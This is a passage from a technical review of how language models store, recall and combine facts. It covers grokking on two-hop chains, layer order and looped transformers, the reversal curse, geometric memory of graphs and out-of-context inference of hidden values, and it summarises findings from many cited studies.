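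To find out what changed during this plateau, they saved one model's attention patterns at several checkpoints and imposed them on new models throughout training. Models given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau. Patterns from early in training were worse than untrained ones, because they put too little attention on the name and too much on words that indicate the type of attribute. This is good evidence that the lookup circuit forms before the model learns the facts. Training on some people more often than others also shortened the plateau, which may partly explain why including well-documented people helped with the others in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment.

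Two further results matter for extracting facts by fine-tuning. As soon as the model learned about people in the data set, it also began to make confident but wrong predictions about people outside it, though it was less confident about them than about people in the data set. Fine-tuning on new people also damaged the stored facts within a few hundred steps, while fine-tuning on people from the original data did not. Attention patterns barely changed, so Zucchet and colleagues attribute the damage to overwritten memories in the MLP layers.

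### Mixed data and larger models

Real training text contains far more than biographies. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 biographies with web text. When biographies made up 20 percent of the tokens, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of them, even after seeing each about 3,000 times. Above 30 percent, its accuracy began to rise. Similar thresholds appeared in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

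Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate implies that the small model had room for all the biographies several times over. Gu and colleagues argue that training gives capacity to whatever lowers the overall loss most, which is web text below the threshold. The facts seem to be missing here, because the models couldn't complete sentences like those in training, and the loss showed the same threshold. Training on a random subset of the biographies helped, since each remaining fact then appeared more often.

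Adding questions to the training data can also make a model worse at completing biographies. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, Howe and Wingate (2026) trained a 35-million-parameter model on facts about 15,000 people, with ten phrasings of each fact. The model completed 83.8 percent of facts in biographies when trained on biographies alone, but only 18.8 percent when also trained on questions about the same facts, though it answered nearly all the questions. Howe and Wingate interpret this as competition for capacity. However, even at 100 bits per person, the facts total 1.5 million bits, about 2 percent of the model's capacity by Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, so slow or uneven learning seems a likelier cause.

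The advice to paraphrase also has limits. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing some paraphrases with conceptual reformulations, while keeping the number of training tokens fixed, improved recall, even of nearly verbatim sentences. Paraphrasing helped only at smaller batch sizes.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) reports that even frontier models, which had stored nearly all the facts tested, often failed to recall them. Letting the models reason before answering recovered a substantial fraction of the facts they had otherwise failed to recall.

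### Extracting facts nobody has listed

A wrong answer can therefore mean that the model never stored the fact, stored it under a different cue, or needs to write down an intermediate step. Prompting the model with the original text up to the missing attribute helps distinguish the first two possibilities.

Probes can also overstate what a model can answer. The position probe, applied just before the employer's name, was almost perfect on a model that could not answer questions about employers. The name probe is a better guide to simple recall, but a model can still fail to compare two people's majors when a probe can read both from their names. *Inside-Out* (2025) found a similar gap in three ordinary language models. Scoring candidate answers from the models' internal activations revealed more knowledge than any measure based on their outputs, by an average relative margin of 40 percent.

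To fine-tune a model on questions, the researcher needs answers for only some of the people, and the model can then supply facts about the rest. This is an advantage over most probes used on grammars and causal graphs. But the researcher still has to know which names and attributes to ask about.

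## Facts and rules that follow from the training data but were never stated

In the experiments with invented biographies, the training text contained every answer somewhere. An implied fact follows from the training data by a rule but never appears in it. Suppose one document states that Anya's spouse is Ben, and another that Ben's birthplace is Oslo. In a knowledge graph, which draws each fact as a labelled arrow, this is

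$$\text{Anya} \xrightarrow{\text{spouse}} \text{Ben} \xrightarrow{\text{birthplace}} \text{Oslo}.$$

Together, the two arrows imply that Anya's spouse was born in Oslo. Ben, who connects the arrows, is called the bridge, and each arrow is called a hop. A model might store the conclusion during training, compute it when asked, or do neither.

### Chains in a random graph

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) generated a random graph with 2,000 entities and 200 kinds of relation. Each entity had 20 arrows to random other entities, and each arrow was a stated fact, making 40,000 in total. The training data contained all of these and 273,600 two-hop facts, each a chain of two stated facts, such as "Anya, spouse, birthplace: Oslo". The chains used only 95 percent of the stated facts and covered a little over a third of the possible chains. The remaining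 5 percent, the reserved facts, appeared on their own but never in a chain.

After 14,000 training steps, an eight-layer transformer correctly reproduced more than 99 percent of the training facts, but its accuracy on unseen chains had never exceeded 9.2 percent. When Wang and colleagues kept training it, accuracy on unseen chains of ordinary facts rose to nearly 100 percent, but this took about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this long delay between fitting the training data and generalising "grokking". Accuracy on chains of two reserved facts was still zero after two million steps.

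The delay depended on the ratio of two-hop facts to stated facts, which was 7.2 in this run. At a ratio of 18, the model answered 96.7 percent of unseen chains correctly before it had finished fitting the training data. Changing the number of entities while keeping the ratio fixed made little difference, which counts against earlier explanations based on training set size.

### The circuit behind the answers

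To see how the model answered, Wang and colleagues patched activations between runs and used the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the output embeddings to find the highest-scoring token. By layer 5, the vector at "spouse" encodes Ben, while the vector at "birthplace" still encodes the relation. The layers above combine the two and retrieve Oslo.

At the start of grokking, the logit lens could already find the bridge, Ben, in the vector, but patching that vector barely affected the answer. The effect of patching grew as the model learned to handle unseen chains, so for much of training the model made little use of the bridge.

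Wang and colleagues explain the change by counting the facts each solution must store. Memorising everything requires 313,600, while the two-step circuit stores each stated fact at most twice, for a maximum of 80,000. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours the solution that stores less, and increasing it made grokking faster. A higher ratio of two-hop facts means more to memorise, which fits the shorter delay. However, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that grokking and this kind of circuit can occur separately in transformers that share weights between layers, so a delayed rise in accuracy is not enough to show that a model has the circuit.

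### Why the order of layers matters

A transformer can look up Ben's birthplace only after it has identified Ben, so it needs the second fact in a higher layer than the first. When a fact appears as the second hop in training chains, training favors storing a copy of it in a higher layer. A reserved fact never appears in that position, so the model stores it only in the lower layers, which the computation has already passed by the time the first hop is complete.

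In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by mixing the two kinds of fact. The model eventually generalised when the first hop was a reserved fact and the second an ordinary one, but it failed whenever the second hop was a reserved fact, whatever came first. They also found that when the model recalls a single fact, the answer is already present by layer 5, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. Those layers therefore never learn to look up reserved facts. They then trained the upper layers to do so, using hidden vectors as inputs and no chains, and accuracy on the failed chains rose substantially.

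Another remedy is to make the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that both hops look up facts in the same weights. Wang and colleagues found that this let the model generalise to reserved facts, though slowly. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' accuracies for such looped models.

| Model and data | Only the second fact reserved | Both facts reserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 0.97 | 0.84 |
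| Llama-style, symbols | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| GPT-style, natural language | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Llama-style, natural language | 0.74 | 0.62 |

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) also finds that sharing weights is enough for generalisation on this task. But in *DiscoLoop* (2026), a looped transformer still composed facts imperfectly, even though the bridge was available before the second pass began. The order of the layers is therefore not the only obstacle, because the network also has to represent Ben as an answer in a form it can use as an input. The cosine similarity between these two forms was about zero in Zhang and colleagues' standard model and 0.81 in the looped model.

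### Comparing two facts

Wang and colleagues' second task avoids the problem of order. It has 1,000 entities with 20 attributes each, such as age, and every attribute takes one of 20 ordered values. The model has to say whether one entity is younger than, older than or the same age as another. The model again generalised only after a long delay, but this time it also succeeded on reserved facts, which were values that had never appeared in any comparison it was trained on.

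Comparing two ages is different because neither lookup depends on the other. The model retrieves both ages in the lower layers and compares them in the upper ones, so it needs only one copy of each fact. This may also help explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's biography models could compare birth months but not the "luckiness" of two majors. The second task requires finding each person's major and then using it to look up the score.

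In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left the reserved values out of the training data entirely. The text only compared those entities, about 50 times each, with others whose values were stated. For example, if Anya is older than someone aged 11 and younger than someone aged 13, she must be 12. In new comparisons between pairs of these entities, the model was correct 99.3 percent of the time, where guessing would score 33.3 percent. It also gave most of the missing values correctly when asked for them directly.

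### Two hops in larger language models

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran the test on pre-trained language models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They invented 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 paraphrases of each fact. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop questions. For the other 243, the models recalled the individual facts and usually answered the two-hop questions correctly if they could first write the linking name, such as "Hay". When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

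Layer order alone should not cause such a complete failure, because if the model stored facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order. Balesni and colleagues also forced the order by training the first fact in each pair into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24, but accuracy did not improve.

The training mixture is a more likely cause. It had at most 0.5 two-hop facts per stated fact, while *Grokking in the Wild* (2025) puts the threshold for slow generalisation at about 3.6. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge this difference but point out that ordinary pre-training text may not reach such ratios either.

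The models did better when only the first fact was invented. After learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, Llama could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language without first writing "Scala". Across 17 such data sets, it answered about 20 percent of two-hop questions correctly, compared with 65 percent of questions about the real second fact on its own. Balesni and colleagues do not explain this success, but it resembles Zhang and colleagues' result, because the new fact came first and the pre-training data had probably used the facts about Scala in many contexts.

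Models could also combine two invented facts that appeared in the same training document, but this is weaker evidence of reasoning because the document lets a model associate Russ directly with Showing.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, traces many of these failures to how the model represents the intermediate entity. Shi taught models that a person had become a citizen of, say, Japan, then asked for the head of state of that person's country. The models recalled the new fact at least 97 percent of the time but correctly answered only about 30 percent of the two-hop questions. The vector for "that person's country" was no closer to the one for "Japan" than before the fact was taught. When Shi replaced it with the vector the model forms when reading the word "Japan", one model's accuracy rose to about 54 percent, from between 21 and 28 percent depending on how the fact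 had been taught.

Adding a training term that pulls the two vectors together raised accuracy on two-hop questions to 62 to 71 percent across three models. The original models scored 51 to 54 percent on the same chains with their original facts. Since the patch supplied only the bridge, the second lookup must have been intact. Shi's method applies to bridges the model already knows, so it does not solve chains like Russ, Hay and Showing. Longer chains may also work differently. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that the hops of two-hop questions followed the order of the layers, but this order broke down as the number of hops grew.

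### Facts in reverse

A single fact can also imply another. If Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, then the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on such statements about invented celebrities. One set of 30 facts always put the name first and another always put the description first, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. A third set gave both orders, to teach the model that facts can be reversed.

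| Order in training | Questions in the same order (%) | Questions in reverse (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

When the model saw a description, it gave the correct name no more probability than a random one. GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. That comparison is less conclusive because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4's training text contained. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch when they gave a person's attributes and asked for the name.

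Berglund and colleagues suggest that the cause is how training updates the model. Learning to predict B after A may add information about B to the representation of A, but the update need not add information about A to the representation of B. The associative memory from the section on biographies has the same asymmetry, since a matrix that turns the input vector for A into the output vector for B returns only interference when the input is B. Models can reverse a fact that appears in the prompt, where attention can reach both parts.

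Most remedies for the reversal curse change what the model predicts. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), a fine-tuning method called BICO raised Llama's accuracy on one reversal task by about 70 points. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) avoids reversed data by adding statements that link an entity to itself. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on half of the reversal tasks.

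Training a model to fill in hidden parts of sentences can help it reverse facts without necessarily teaching it that "A is B" implies "B is A". Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) studied such methods in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. With one method, the model reversed held-out facts 99.5 percent of the time on a simple data set, but this fell to zero when it never had to predict A during training. The internal vectors for a fact and its reverse were also far apart, and a linear probe found no consistent step from one to the other. The researchers conclude that the models probably store the two as separate entries, though a nonlinear link remains possible. If the entries are separate, the model learned the reversed fact from an additional training signal and did not derive it from the original.

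### The shape of a graph

An associative memory of a graph stores only the links that appear in training. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) found that models can also arrange their embeddings so that the distances between them reflect the whole graph.

If the training data contains two separate chains, a–b–c and d–e–f, a lookup table of its linked pairs has no entry for a and c or for a and f. Vectors can represent the same data by giving each chain its own direction, perpendicular to the other. If a and c have length 0.59 and b has length 0.84 along the first chain's direction, the dot product is 0.5 for a and b, 0.35 for a and c, and zero for a and f. The vectors therefore show that a and c belong together, although no training example contained both.

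These numbers come from the strongest eigenvectors of the graph's adjacency matrix $A$. Each entry of $A^\ell$ counts the $\ell$-step routes between two nodes. The strongest eigenvectors dominate these powers of $A$, so they carry information about nodes several steps apart.

The main experiment used graphs in which many separate paths branch out from one root. Given the last node of a path, the model had to name the first node after the root. If the model stored the links as a lookup table, it would have to step backwards through the whole path, which should be extremely hard to learn without feedback on the intermediate steps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models on every link and on the answers for 75 percent of the paths. On the remaining paths, accuracy reached 100 percent in some settings, with graphs of up to 50,000 nodes and paths of up to ten steps.

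The model can do this because its embeddings placed the last node of a path closer to the first node of that path than to the first nodes of other paths, so finding the answer took one comparison. This pattern appeared even when the researchers trained the model only on individual links, which gave it no reward for working out the paths. They also report that models fail at the path task if their embeddings are frozen, which suggests that the arrangement matters.

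Wang and colleagues explain grokking by a saving in storage, but that does not explain this result, because on sparse graphs the geometric arrangement takes about as much information as a lookup table. The geometry is also slower to learn, taking about 100 training steps in small graphs where a lookup table could form in two. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the geometry in a simpler two-layer model to a bias of training towards the strongest eigenvectors, but they leave open why deeper networks learn it instead of a lookup table. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives theoretical support for this kind of storage by showing that, with learned embeddings, the embedding dimension needs to grow only logarithmically with the number of subjects.

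Closeness in such a space implies that a and c are related but not how, and it could lead a model to associate unrelated things. The large graphs also needed training examples in both directions along each link because of the reversal curse.

### Naming a hidden rule

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can state what scattered evidence implies. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and unknown cities labelled with codes such as "City 50337". One example gave the distance between City 50337 and Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. No single distance identifies the city, but several together show that it is Paris. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the unknown city and added noise to the distances. The models named the unknown cities correctly 56 percent of the time on average.

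Other tasks gave mixed results:

- Models trained on input–output pairs from 19 simple functions could often write the definition, such as x + 14, but they struggled with more complex functions. They beat the baseline by only 6 percent when they had to apply one learned function to the result of another.
- Models trained on coin flips gave unreliable estimates of a coin's bias. Still, the probabilities they assigned were enough to tell a bias of 0.7 from 0.8 in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.
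- When each example came from one of two unnamed functions, the models identified the pair more often than the baseline, but still poorly.

GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt than it did after fine-tuning. Treutlein and colleagues take this as evidence that the fine-tuned models inferred the hidden values during training, rather than recalling examples and solving the problem when asked.

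This differs from recovering a planted rule in a model trained from scratch, because GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and how to write a Python function. Fine-tuning only had to connect a new label with that existing knowledge. A transformer trained only on distances might learn the coordinates of Paris, but it could not name or describe the city. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels et al., 2025) found that in many cases of out-of-context reasoning, fine-tuning essentially adds one constant vector that steers the model towards a general concept.

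### Stored, worked out or missing

A model seems most likely to store an implied fact when that fact improves many other predictions. Anya's age helps predict about 50 comparisons, and the fact that City 50337 is Paris helps predict about 5,000 distances. Geometric memory is the exception, since it appears even when it doesn't improve predictions in this way during training.

Chained facts favour working out the answer when it is needed over storing it in advance. Wang and colleagues' graph implies hundreds of thousands of two-hop facts, which a model can derive from two stored copies of the 40,000 stated facts. A researcher who searched such a model for a stored list of conclusions would miss most of what it can answer. They would do better to look for the bridge, the entity that links the two facts, and patch its representation to check that changing it changes the answer.

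A model that fails to answer a question correctly may still have learned the facts needed to answer it. Balesni and colleagues' models could combine their facts once they had written down the bridge entity that links them. Reversing a fact involves no bridge entity to write down, but the forward fact is still in the weights. A researcher with a list of names could ask the model about each one and use the answers to build a reverse index. Without the list, the researcher has no obvious way to start.
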